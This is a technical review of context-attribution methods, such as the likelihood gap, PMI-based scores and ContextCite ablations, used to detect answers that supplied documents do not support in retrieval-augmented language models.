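# Low context attribution as a sign of ungrounded answers in retrieval-augmented language models

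## What it means for an answer to be grounded in supplied documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds relevant documents, and a language model answers a question with those documents in its prompt. Web-search assistants, support bots that consult a manual and legal tools that consult case files all work this way. RAG is appealing because users can check the answer against its sources, but models still write sentences that the sources do not support. Context attribution, a family of methods that might catch such sentences, scores how much each supplied document led the model to write a given piece of text. If every document scores low for a sentence, the documents seem not to have influenced it, and people often take that as a warning that the documents do not support it. How reliable the warning is depends on what the scores measure and on what "grounded" means,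 since the word is ambiguous.

### How documents and memory enter an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their retriever searched a copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million 100-word chunks, for those that best matched the question. Their generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, then used the question and the retrieved text to write the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They trained the retriever and generator together, but most systems now work without this joint training and paste the retrieved text into the prompt of a general-purpose model. The pasted text is the context, and a passage is any unit of it (a sentence, a paragraph, a chunk) that one can score or remove.

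The generator also stores facts from its training in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Lewis and colleagues called this store parametric memory to distinguish it from the searchable index of documents. When no retrieved document contained the correct answer to a question from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, their system still gave that answer 11.8% of the time. The system can also draw on both memory and documents within a single phrase. When it wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, it gave one document a high weight at the word "Sun", then weighted the documents about equally for the rest of the title *The Sun Also Rises*. A generator of the same kind completed the title when given the opening words and no documents.

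Correct documents in the prompt therefore do not guarantee an answer that follows them. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) notes that the generator may ignore relevant evidence, distort it or overgeneralise from it. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses from six models that were given the relevant text, and human annotators found at least one unsupported or contradicted passage in 43.1% of the responses. The models date from 2023, so the rate is no guide to current systems.

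Answers can be ungrounded because models often ignore context that contradicts what they learned in training (Augenstein, 2026, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*). Published estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In one earlier experiment, models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time, while in another they switched to the document's answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes much of the gap to the documents used. The first experiment swapped names inside existing passages, which left detectable inconsistencies, and the second used fluent counter-evidence.

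Jeripity Venkata then tested five models by giving each a single sentence that contradicted a fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model had first committed to its own answer, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. All five models followed the sentence less often when the fact was about a popular subject. So how often a model follows its documents varies with the wording of the prompt and with how well it learned the fact. Because the inserted sentences were false, a model that followed them gave an answer that was supported by its context but untrue, which is one reason to distinguish support from truth.

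### Support, dependence and truth

Three properties of a sentence tend to run together under "grounded".

Support is a relation between a sentence and the documents. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defines it as "Attributable to Identified Sources". *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) summarises the test in two steps. The sentence is first rewritten so that it stands on its own, because a sentence like "It starts at 8" cannot be checked until someone fills in what starts, where and on which day. The second step is to ask whether a person would accept "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the rewritten sentence. The sentence need not match the source's wording, since a paraphrase or a logical consequence can also pass. The test does not refer to the model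 that wrote the sentence.

Dependence is how much the model's production of the sentence would change if the documents were different or absent. A careful reader can judge support from the documents and the answer, but determining dependence requires an experiment on the model or a look at its internal workings.

Whether the supplied documents support an answer is a separate question from whether the answer is true. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of question answering about climate, shows the difference in practice. It scores faithfulness, which there means support, by checking each claim against the passages that the system retrieved. It scores factuality by searching a wider knowledge base for evidence about the same claim, so the two results can differ.

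Papers use "grounded" and related terms inconsistently. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) treats "adherence", "faithfulness", "groundedness" and "attribution" as synonyms for support. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) reserves "citation faithfulness" for a citation whose document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A "grounded" sentence may therefore be one that the documents support, one that they influenced, or both. Calling the first kind "supported" and the second "dependent" avoids the confusion.

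An answer can be supported by the supplied documents without depending on them, or depend on them without being supported. Suppose a hotel's assistant answers guests' questions from an information sheet. The sheet lists breakfast hours of 7 to 10 on weekdays and 8 to 11 at weekends, and includes a note that the nearby Louvre holds the *Mona Lisa*.

| | The model depended on the sheet | The model did not depend on the sheet |
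|---|---|---|
| **The sheet supports the sentence** | Read and reported: "Breakfast starts at 8 on Saturday." | Recalled from memory, but also in the documents: "The Louvre holds the *Mona Lisa*." |
| **The sheet does not support the sentence** | Misread: "Breakfast starts at 7 on Saturday." | Invented, or recalled with no support: "The hotel has a rooftop pool." |

In real answers, dependence comes in degrees and one sentence can mix several claims, but every cell has documented cases. In an example from the data of Niu and colleagues, the passage recommended 3D ultrasound scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and gave 24 to 30 weeks as the best time for pictures, but the model wrote that 20 to 32 weeks gives the best pictures. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) includes a summary that called "the current fleet" over budget and overdue, when in the transcript that description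 applied to the fleet meant to replace it. Both sentences are unsupported but depend heavily on the source, since neither error could have arisen without it.

A model can state something from memory that the documents also support. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model asked for Germany's capital answers "Berlin" from memory and then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalization, and the output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the document. Models can also add claims that the documents don't support. Tang and colleagues found these additions especially common when they asked for a summary of a topic that the transcript barely mentioned, and most of the models filled the gap with inferences from their own knowledge.

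A sentence in any of the four cells can be true or false. If the hotel moved its weekend breakfast to 9 and never updated the sheet, the sentence the model read and reported is false. "The Louvre closes on Tuesdays" is true, but the sheet does not support it. Niu and colleagues found many sentences like this and counted them as hallucinations, the field's usual word for fabricated or unsupported output, but tagged those that may be correct as "implicit_true". Counting them seems right for a system meant to answer from its documents, though a user who only wants correct answers might prefer to accept them.

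### The inference from low dependence to missing support

Low context attribution serves as a warning because, if the model depended little on the documents for a sentence, the documents probably do not support it. Bouke (2026) explains in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* that a sentence tends to become less probable when a passage that supports it is removed, whereas a sentence that comes mostly from the model's prior knowledge tends to change little. Bouke presents this as an empirical signal of dependence, not a definition of support.

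The inference treats the table's right-hand column as if it contained only the lower cell, but sentences in the upper cell also score low. "The Louvre holds the *Mona Lisa*" scores low because the model could produce it without the document, so flagging it as ungrounded is a false alarm. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives a software example, in which a correct passage about the pandas library may score low because the model has already learned the same fact. The opposite failure occurs in the misread cell, where dependence is high and an unsupported sentence is therefore not flagged.

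How well a low dependence score identifies unsupported sentences depends on how many sentences of each kind the model writes. Suppose it writes 100 sentences, 90 of which the documents support. It recalled 20 of those 90 from memory and drew the other 70 from the documents. Of the 10 unsupported sentences, 8 were invented or recalled and 2 came from misreading the documents. A perfect measure of dependence on the documents would give low scores to 28 sentences, of which 8, or 29%, are unsupported. A low score is informative, since only 10% of all the sentences are unsupported. But most of the sentences with low scores are supported, and the measure misses the 2 that came from misreading. Measuring dependence more accurately would not change these numbers, because the example already assumes a perfect measure.

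The proportions also depend on the task. A summary of last week's council meeting contains little that a model could have memorised, so the troublesome upper cell is nearly empty, but answers to general-knowledge questions may fill it. Bouke therefore considers the signal suited to text built from the context, such as summaries, and treats short factual answers as the limit of its use.

### What caused the text and what supports it

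The same split appears in the literature as two kinds of attribution, corroborative and contributive. Worledge and colleagues introduced these terms because two research communities were using "attribution" for unrelated techniques. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement, regardless of which model produced it. Contributive attribution finds sources that influenced the model to produce the statement. Worledge and colleagues restricted it to training data, asking how the model would have behaved if a given document had been missing from its training.

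*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of contributive attribution to the prompt. In the paper's terms, a contributive attribution identifies the sources that cause a model to generate a statement, while a corroborative one identifies the sources that support or imply it. The paper illustrates the value of contributive attribution with a model that misinterprets a fact in the context and writes something inaccurate. A corroborative method may return nothing, because nothing in the context supports the statement. A contributive method should return the passage the model misinterpreted, so that a person can correct the error.

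They also say that when a model writes a statement from what it learned in training, context attribution should assign the statement to no part of the context. A low score in that case means the method is working as intended. The score measures how much the context caused the model to write the statement, and it misleads only when someone reads it as an answer to the corroborative question of whether the context supports the statement.

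### Probabilities and the parts of a model

Methods for measuring dependence draw on a few facts about how language models work. At each step a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer R, given context C and question Q, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens r₁, r₂ and so on:

p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × p(r₃ | C, Q, r₁, r₂) × …

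Because long products become very small, researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum that they can average over the tokens of a sentence. A model, called the scorer, can compute the probability of each token in a finished answer without generating the answer again, either with the documents in the prompt or without them. In the hotel example, a scorer might give "8" a probability of 0.95 with the sheet and 0.2 without it, while "Lisa" after "Mona" would stay near 1 either way. The scorer can be a different model from the one that wrote the answer, but then its dependence on the documents is only a proxy for the original model's.

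Other methods examine the model's internal computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token position carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has many attention heads, which move information between positions. A head working on the current token gives a weight to each earlier token and copies in information in proportion to that weight. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, and researchers associate them with recalling facts from training. The logit lens takes the residual stream after a middle layer and passes it straight to the model's final output step, which gives the next-token probabilities the model would have produced had it stopped there. These probabilities are approximate because middle layers may not store information in the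 form the final step expects.

There is some evidence that attention heads retrieve information from the documents while feed-forward layers supply trained knowledge, but this division is not fixed. Jeripity Venkata cites experiments attributing departures from the context to heads that failed to retain what they had attended to and to feed-forward layers that overwrote it with trained knowledge. However, some heads also mostly supply trained knowledge, and *Memory vs. Context* (2026) cites a finding that "context heads" and "memory heads" can swap roles after a slight change in how strongly the document and the model's memory conflict.

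### Scoring a detector, and the main test sets

Researchers mostly compare detectors of unsupported sentences by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported sentence gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen supported one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on how rare unsupported sentences are, which makes results easier to compare, but it also doesn't show how many of the flagged sentences are false alarms. In the hundred invented sentences above, a score that rates dependence only as low or high has an AUC of about 0.79, but 20 of the 28 sentences it flags are supported.

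RAGTruth, one of four test sets that recur in this work, is a collection of responses compiled by Niu and colleagues. It covers question answering, news summaries and short descriptions of businesses written from structured data. Human annotators marked the unsupported stretches of text and separated baseless additions, which the documents do not mention, from conflicts, which contradict the documents. Baseless additions were much more common. These judgments are not always clear-cut, and two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of individual stretches. To label sentences, Bouke counts a sentence as unsupported if it overlaps a marked stretch.

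TofuEval contains 1,479 single-topic summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. Professional linguists judged whether the transcript stated or implied the content of each summary sentence.

RAGBench is far larger, with 100,000 examples from twelve existing datasets in five fields, including medicine, law and finance. Its labels come from GPT-4, and Friel and colleagues found that they agreed with human judgements on 93% of responses to questions about a Jeep manual. They also had GPT-4 mark which parts of the documents each response used, which they called "utilization". GPT-4 assigned this label by reading the texts, so it does not establish that a response depended on the documents, because a reader cannot tell whether the model copied a fact from them or recalled a matching one.

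*The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024) comes closest to dealing with that problem. Its questions come from Wikipedia sentences whose information appeared only after 22 February 2024, too late for the tested models to have learned it in training. Ridder and Schilling asked each question twice, once with the relevant passage in the prompt and once with unrelated text, and GPT-4o labelled the resulting 19,731 sentences. Because the models can recall very little of this information, the dataset contains almost none of the cases that produce false alarms. A good result on HalluRAG is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would treat a well-known fact such as "The Louvre holds the *Mona Lisa*".

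## Comparing a sentence's probability with and without the documents

The simplest way to test whether a finished answer depends on the documents is to compare each sentence's probability with the documents in the prompt and without them.

### The likelihood gap

The scorer makes two passes over the fixed answer, one with the context and the question in the prompt and one with the question alone, so every token gets two probabilities. Subtracting the second log-probability from the first, and averaging over the tokens of one sentence, gives that sentence's likelihood gap. Bouke defines it, for a sentence S of n tokens, in this way:

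gap(S) = (1/n) × Σ [log p(rₜ | C, Q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − log p(rₜ | Q, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)]

The sum runs over the tokens rₜ in S, and the logarithms are natural. Both terms are conditioned on the question and all the answer's earlier text, so only the context differs. Two passes are enough for any number of sentences in the answer.

Suppose the hotel's information sheet gives the price of parking, and the assistant writes "Parking costs £14 daily". Treating each word as one token, and with invented probabilities:

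| Token | With the sheet | Without it | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| costs | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| £14 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 3.22 |
| daily | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| **Average (the gap)** | | | **1.03** |

A gap of 1.03 means the sheet made the tokens about 2.8 times as probable on average (geometric mean). The price accounts for more than three-quarters of the total, because without the sheet a scorer can predict the general form of such a sentence but not the number.

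Suppose the sheet also gives the Louvre's address, and a guest asks where the museum is. The tokens of "It is in Paris" might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.9 with the sheet, and 0.88, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.89 without it (also invented). The gap is only about 0.02, even though the sheet supports this sentence as well as it supports the price.

The gap also has a meaning in information theory. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two events is the logarithm of how much more probable they are together than they would be if they were independent. Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, apply it to a response R and a document C, given the conversation so far, Q:

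PMI(R; C | Q) = log [p(R, C | Q) / (p(R | Q) × p(C | Q))] = log [p(R | C, Q) / p(R | Q)]

The second step works because p(R, C | Q) equals p(R | C, Q) × p(C | Q). The document's probability, p(C | Q), cancels, so nobody has to estimate it. This leaves the sum of the token differences, which is 4.12 in the parking example. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens gives the likelihood gap.

Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) explain both the subtraction and the averaging in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*. A summary that is probable on its own gets a high probability even after a barely related document, and subtracting its probability without the document corrects for this. Averaging over tokens keeps the score from depending mainly on the length of the text.

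### Comparing whole distributions

The gap considers only the tokens that the answer contains. Bouke also computes a version that compares the scorer's complete next-token distributions at each position. If P is the distribution with the context, P′ the distribution without it and M the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, P′) = ½ Σ P(v) log [P(v) / M(v)] + ½ Σ P′(v) log [P′(v) / M(v)]

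where each sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when no token is possible under both.

The two measures can disagree. For example, the scorer might give "£14" and "£20" a probability of 0.5 each with the sheet, and "£14" and "£10" a probability of 0.5 each without it. The log-probability of the written token, "£14", does not change, but the divergence is about 0.35, half the maximum, because the alternatives changed. The divergence is never negative, so it does not show whether the documents made the written token more or less probable. Bouke found the plain gap in log-probability to be the better detector.

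### Earlier scores for whole outputs

Before Bouke applied this comparison to single sentences, other researchers had used it to give one score to a whole summary, reply or answer. They differed in what they removed and how they measured the change.

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021) introduced CoCo (Counterfactual Consistency), a score for summaries, in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*. They reasoned that a summariser's output depends partly on the document and partly on language patterns it learned in training. Those patterns might put "green leaves" into a summary of an article about red maple leaves. CoCo subtracts their effect to isolate the effect of the document.

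Xie and colleagues masked the parts of an article relevant to the summary's key words, such as nouns and verbs, and averaged the fall in raw probability over those words. They avoided giving the scorer an empty document, the obvious way to isolate habit, because a summariser that has never seen an empty input may give almost zero probability to every token. One article in their tests reported that Tiger Woods had practised at Augusta National on Monday, and the summary called Woods "the American". "Monday" scored 0.63 and "Augusta" 0.41, but "American" scored only 0.03 because nothing in the article gave Woods's nationality. The low score correctly identified a word that was true but unsupported by the article.

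On one set of news summaries, scores from masking whole sentences had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, compared with 0.55 for masking the entire article. The difference is small, so masking the entire article may be an acceptable shortcut.

Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, did remove the whole document. Their scorer was LLaMa-7B, a general-purpose model that had no special training in summarising. Their score, FFLM, combines three changes in probability:

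- how much the document raises the probability of the summary, which is the contrast described above;
- how much the summary raises the probability of the document;
- how much the summary's probability rises when the scorer sees a copy of the summary before the document. A large rise counts against the summary, since the document alone should have made a supported summary probable.

The first change alone correlated weakly with human ratings, at 0.12 to 0.32 across five datasets, compared with 0.19 to 0.74 for the third change alone and 0.27 to 0.72 for the full combination. But the first and third changes performed about equally well on the two datasets of very short, heavily reworded summaries. When Jia and colleagues sorted the errors by type, the first two changes were best at catching claims that were not in the article, and the third was better at catching wrong details and faulty links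 between sentences. This fits the distinction between invented and misread sentences, since a misread sentence still depends on the document.

Without the question before it, a reply such as "Yes, since 1994" has little meaning, and its probability is a weak sign of whether the document supports it. Nandwani and colleagues therefore kept the dialogue history in both passes and removed the document from only one. Their score, PMI-Faith, had an AUC of 0.91 on 11,059 replies labelled by human annotators, and 0.86 when they left the history out of both passes. The likelihood gap keeps the question in both passes for the same reason.

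*ConSens* (Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) scores answers to questions about a supplied text. It first drops function words and any word that appears in the question, since their probabilities change little whether or not the model sees the text. It then averages the inverse probabilities, 1/p, of the remaining words, once without the text and once with it. If E is the average without the text and C the average with it, the score is (E − C) / (E + C), which lies between −1 and 1.

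In its first experiment, ConSens separated "grounded" from "ungrounded" answers with an AUC of 0.92. However, ChatGPT wrote the "ungrounded" answers without seeing the passage, which may well have supported some of them. The result therefore shows that the score detects whether a model had the documents, which is closer to measuring whether an answer depends on the documents than whether they support it.

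Applying each formula to the two invented sentences shows how much the choice of measure matters. The figures leave out the effect of the word filters in CoCo and ConSens.

| Score | What it removes | What it measures | "Parking costs £14 daily" | "It is in Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo | Source text relevant to the key words | Average fall in raw probability | 0.26 | 0.015 |
| FFLM, first change only | The whole document | Average log difference, with more weight on tokens that are probable given the document | 1.83 | 0.04 |
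| PMI-Faith | The document, but not the conversation | Total log difference | 4.12 | 0.07 |
| ConSens | The whole context | Contrast between average inverse probabilities | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood gap | The whole context | Average log difference in one sentence | 1.03 | 0.02 |

All five separate the two sentences, but they weigh the tokens differently. In raw probability, "Parking" falls by 0.40 and "£14" by 0.48, which makes them look about equally dependent on the sheet. The drops in log probability are 0.69 and 3.22, which better reflect that, without the sheet, the scorer could often predict the first word but almost never the second. ConSens gives unexpected words even more weight. The inverse probability of "£14" rises from 2 to 50 and far outweighs the other three words, so one surprising word can decide the score.

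### Scoring by sentence instead of by answer

The gap of a whole answer is the average of its sentences' gaps, weighted by their length, so one unsupported sentence can go unnoticed. If an answer has nine sentences with a gap of 1.03 and one invented sentence of the same length with a gap of 0.02, the average is 0.93. An answer with ten supported sentences that each have a gap of 0.93 has the same average. Scoring each sentence separately reveals the difference and requires no extra computation by the model, because the two passes have already produced a value for every token. Bouke found that sentence-level scoring ranked unsupported sentences better on all three test sets.

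A sentence can hide an unsupported claim in the same way. In "Parking costs £14 daily, and staff will fetch your car", the price keeps the average high even if nothing in the sheet supports the claim about staff. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) scores individual tokens because unsupported content often occupies only a short stretch of an answer. But scores for shorter spans are noisier, since an average over four tokens depends heavily on each of them.

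Splitting an answer into sentences also creates false alarms. Suppose the assistant writes "Parking costs £14 daily" and then "Two days come to £28". The second pass omits the sheet but still includes the first sentence, from which the scorer can calculate £28. The second sentence therefore gets a small gap even though the sheet supports it. A score for the whole answer avoids this because it counts the sheet's contribution where the price first appears.

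Furumai and colleagues try to correct for this indirect influence. They compare the scorer's internal representation of each token with and without the documents, then subtract the changes in the earlier answer tokens that the token attends to. A trained classifier uses both the original change and the remainder, which helps it tell whether a token is supported indirectly, through earlier tokens, or not at all.

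### Topic and wording

Documents also raise the probability of sentences that they do not support. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan et al., 2025) showed that language models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt. This happened even with a single random word unrelated to the question, and the increase could be 10-fold to 100-fold. If the hotel's sheet mentions a pool table in the bar, "The hotel has a rooftop pool" may become more probable just because the sheet contains the word "pool".

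The effect extends to whole sentences that are not in the documents. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured it in the same unit as the likelihood gap. They put an opinion from a survey of social values into the prompt, followed by a question on another subject, and scored various sentences as the reply. The opposite opinion gained roughly 0.4 to 0.6 per token in the smallest models and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest, even though the prompt does not support it. An exact copy of the opinion in the prompt gained between 3.35 and 3.91 in the Qwen3 models.

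A gain of 1.0 is about as large as the gap for the supported parking sentence. The effect is probably smaller in RAG, because the question usually introduces the topic in both passes, whereas Liu and Chu's question did not. But it does not disappear. In their second experiment, Vankov and colleagues scored answers about biomedical abstracts, first with the full abstract and then without the two sentences the question was based on. The average ConSens score fell from 0.95 to 0.27, but some answers still scored close to 1. The remaining sentences may have supported a few of those answers, but most more likely scored high because they shared the subject and terminology of those sentences.

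Copied wording biases the score most. Tam and colleagues paired supported summaries with unsupported ones and checked which got the higher PMI per token. The language model BLOOM gave the supported summary the higher PMI 72.4% of the time when another model had written the unsupported one in its own words, but only 9.6% of the time when the unsupported one consisted of sentences copied from the article, which can mislead out of context. *The Exploration of Knowledge-Preserving Prompts for Document Summarisation* (2023) reports a similar bias in CoCo, which gave higher scores to summaries that used more of the article's exact words than to summaries that were more often factually consistent with it.

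### Negative gaps

Documents that contradict a sentence can make it less probable than it would be without them. Vankov and colleagues give the example of an answer that describes David Baker as "a biochemist and computational biologist". The answer scored 0.91 with a context about David Baker the protein scientist, and −0.94 with a context that described David Baker as an English professional footballer.

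A detector should therefore keep the sign of the gap, because a negative gap is more suspicious than a gap of zero. A detector that flags the lowest values will catch negative gaps. One that uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the absolute size of the gap would treat the footballer case as strong dependence and not flag the sentence.

A negative gap is a reason to suspect a contradiction, but a contradicted sentence can also have a positive gap. The hotel's sheet contradicts "Breakfast starts at 7 on Saturday" but may still make it more probable, because the sheet gives 7 as the weekday time. Liu and Chu similarly found that true and false versions of a statement raised each other's probability.

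### The empty prompt

Removing the documents takes away the evidence, but it also shortens the prompt, moves the answer to an earlier position, and may leave an instruction to answer from the documents with nothing to refer to. Bouke points out that these other changes can account for part of the gap between the two probabilities.

A related problem arises in machine translation. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021) measured how much the surrounding text helps a system translate a sentence by comparing a model that uses the context with one that does not. If the two models are trained separately, some of the difference comes from the training. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) notes that training a single model to translate both with and without context removes this problem. General-purpose models have seen many prompts without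 documents, so the problem affects them less than CoCo's summariser, but a prompt template whose context section is left empty is still unusual.

Irrelevant text is not a neutral substitute either. The David Baker answer scored −0.10 when Vankov and colleagues used the nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as the context. LUMINA, a detector that compares the real documents with randomly chosen ones, at least keeps a context in the prompt for both measurements.

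### The scorer and the author

The model that wrote an answer often cannot score it, because many hosted models do not provide the probabilities of a given text. None of Bouke's six scorers had written the answers they scored, and Furumai and colleagues designed their method to examine a closed model's answers with an open model.

The scorer may then depend on the documents more or less than the author did. The gap will be large if the author recalled an obscure fact that the scorer never learned, even though the author never used the documents. It will be small if the author read the fact in the documents but the scorer had already memorized it.

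Using a scorer related to the model that wrote the answer reduces the problem. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to score answers written by a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family, removing parts of the context in turn. The small models' scores correlated highly with the large model's own. These models share an architecture and training data, so the result may not carry over to a scorer from another developer.

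A model other than the one that wrote the answer can be better at judging whether the documents support it. Xie and colleagues chose an independent scorer because they thought a model would bias the score of its own summary. Vankov and colleagues used a model of only 1 billion parameters, citing evidence that small models tend to follow the context more than their own memory. A 70-billion-parameter scorer did no better in two of their three experiments and worse in the third, where its AUC was 0.82 against 0.88 for the small model. A scorer that has memorized few facts has to get more of them from the documents, so fewer supported sentences should score near zero. But this also makes it a poor guide to whether the model that wrote the answer used the documents at all, if that model has memorized more.

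## Removing passages one at a time or in random groups

The likelihood gap measures how much the whole context raised a sentence's probability, but it does not show which passage was responsible. Someone checking "Parking costs £14 daily" wants to find the line that gives the price. To score each passage, researchers remove part of the context (an ablation), keep the answer fixed and recompute its probability.

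### One passage at a time

The leave-one-out drop of a passage sᵢ is the fall in the answer's log-probability when that passage alone is missing:

drop(sᵢ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

A drop of 0.69 means the answer is half as probable without the passage. R can be the whole answer or one sentence of it, in which case the answer's earlier text stays in the prompt.

Removing passages one at a time from a context of d passages takes d + 1 passes of the scorer, one with the full context and one with each passage removed. Long contexts can therefore require many passes. In the sample that Cohen-Wang and colleagues took from TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the average article had 166 sentences and the longest had 872.

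AttriBoT, the system by Liu and colleagues, approximates these drops with less computation. It stores and reuses the computation for the text before the removed sentence, which made the runs about 1.6 times as fast. A hierarchical search first removes whole paragraphs, then tests single sentences only inside the paragraphs with the largest drops. A small model can also discard most of the context before the large model scores the rest. The ten passages kept by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model included 85% of the ones that stood out for the 70-billion-parameter model. Combining such methods made leave-one-out attribution more than 300 times as fast.

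The hierarchical search assumes that the drop from removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the drops from removing each of its sentences. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, the two had a correlation of 0.97. The assumption would fail if paragraphs often stated the same fact twice, so such repetition was probably rare in HotpotQA.

Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the text around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John instead. Removing larger passages causes this problem less often but locates the evidence less precisely.

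### Random groups

ContextCite removes many passages at once, at random, and uses regression to estimate the effect of each. It adapts LIME, an older method for explaining the decisions of classifiers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the context into d passages, usually sentences.
2. Toss a coin for each passage to decide whether it stays, and record the result as a list v of ones (kept) and zeros (removed). Repeat this n times.
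3. For each list, give the scorer the question and the passages that stayed, and compute the probability p of the original sentence.
4. Convert each probability to its logit, y = ln [p / (1 − p)].
5. Fit a linear model that predicts y from v. The weight of each passage is its attribution score.

The logit is used because a sum of weights can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.8 has 1.39 and 0.05 has −2.94. For a long sentence, whose total probability is tiny, the logit is almost the same as the log-probability. The two differ for short, confident answers. If removing a passage lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-probability falls by only 0.009 but the logit falls by 2.3.

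The linear model has an intercept b and one weight per passage, and the fit chooses them to minimise

(1/2n) × Σ (yᵢ − b − w₁vᵢ₁ − … − w_d vᵢ_d)² + λ × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

The first term is the prediction error over the n ablations. The second is the LASSO penalty, which increases with the absolute size of each weight and so sets most weights to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always used λ = 0.01.

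A weight estimates a passage's average effect when a random half of the other passages is missing, while a leave-one-out drop measures its effect when all the others are present. The two values can differ widely, as they do when a document contains the same information more than once.

### Why 32 ablations can serve 98 sentences

In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 ablations. Ordinary regression could not determine the weights, because with 99 unknowns (counting the intercept) and only 32 equations, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly.

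The fit is possible because only two of the sentences mattered much. The logits fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the two sentences being present or absent, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each. An irrelevant sentence could be mistaken for one of these two only if it was missing from mostly the same ablations. Each ablation removes a sentence with probability one half, so the chance of a match across all 32 is about one in four billion. A search for a few large weights can therefore find them with far fewer ablations than there are sentences.

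Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to k × log d, where k is the number of passages that matter and d is the number in the context. Doubling k therefore doubles the number of ablations needed, while d would have to be squared to have the same effect. Thirty-two ablations may be too few for a sentence that draws on twenty passages.

To check that k is usually small, they removed each sentence of a context by itself and counted it as relevant if the probability changed by a factor of at least two. Few sentences met this threshold, even in long contexts. But this check is a leave-one-out test, so it would count both copies of a repeated fact as irrelevant.

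Sparsity also depends on the size of the passages. With single words as passages, ContextCite still matched or beat the alternatives, but its weights predicted the effects of ablations less well. The ContextCite paper suggests that a statement may depend on many words, and that words interact more strongly than sentences do.

### Testing the scores

ContextCite's main tests used up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail, a collection of news articles for summarising. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini wrote the answers, and each sentence got its own scores. There were two measures:

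- The top-k log-probability drop is the fall in the sentence's log-probability after removing the k passages with the highest scores. The tests used k = 1, 3 and 5. At k = 1 no method can beat leave-one-out, which has already tried every single removal.
- The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses fresh random ablations. It adds up the scores of the passages that stayed in each one, then takes the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. A score of 1 means that the sums put the ablations in exactly the right order.

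With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on both measures. More ablations, up to 256, could improve it further. It also beat the baselines in a smaller test with Llama-3-70B.

In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report a similar test on 1,000 news summaries, using a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the summary's log-probability by 1.38 when ContextCite used 64 ablations and by 0.88 when it used 8. Removing the sentences most similar to the summary lowered it by only 0.46. A drop of 1.38 makes the summary about four times less probable, and a drop of 0.46 makes it about 1.6 times less probable.

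These results are good evidence that ContextCite finds the passages an answer depended on, but neither measure tests support.

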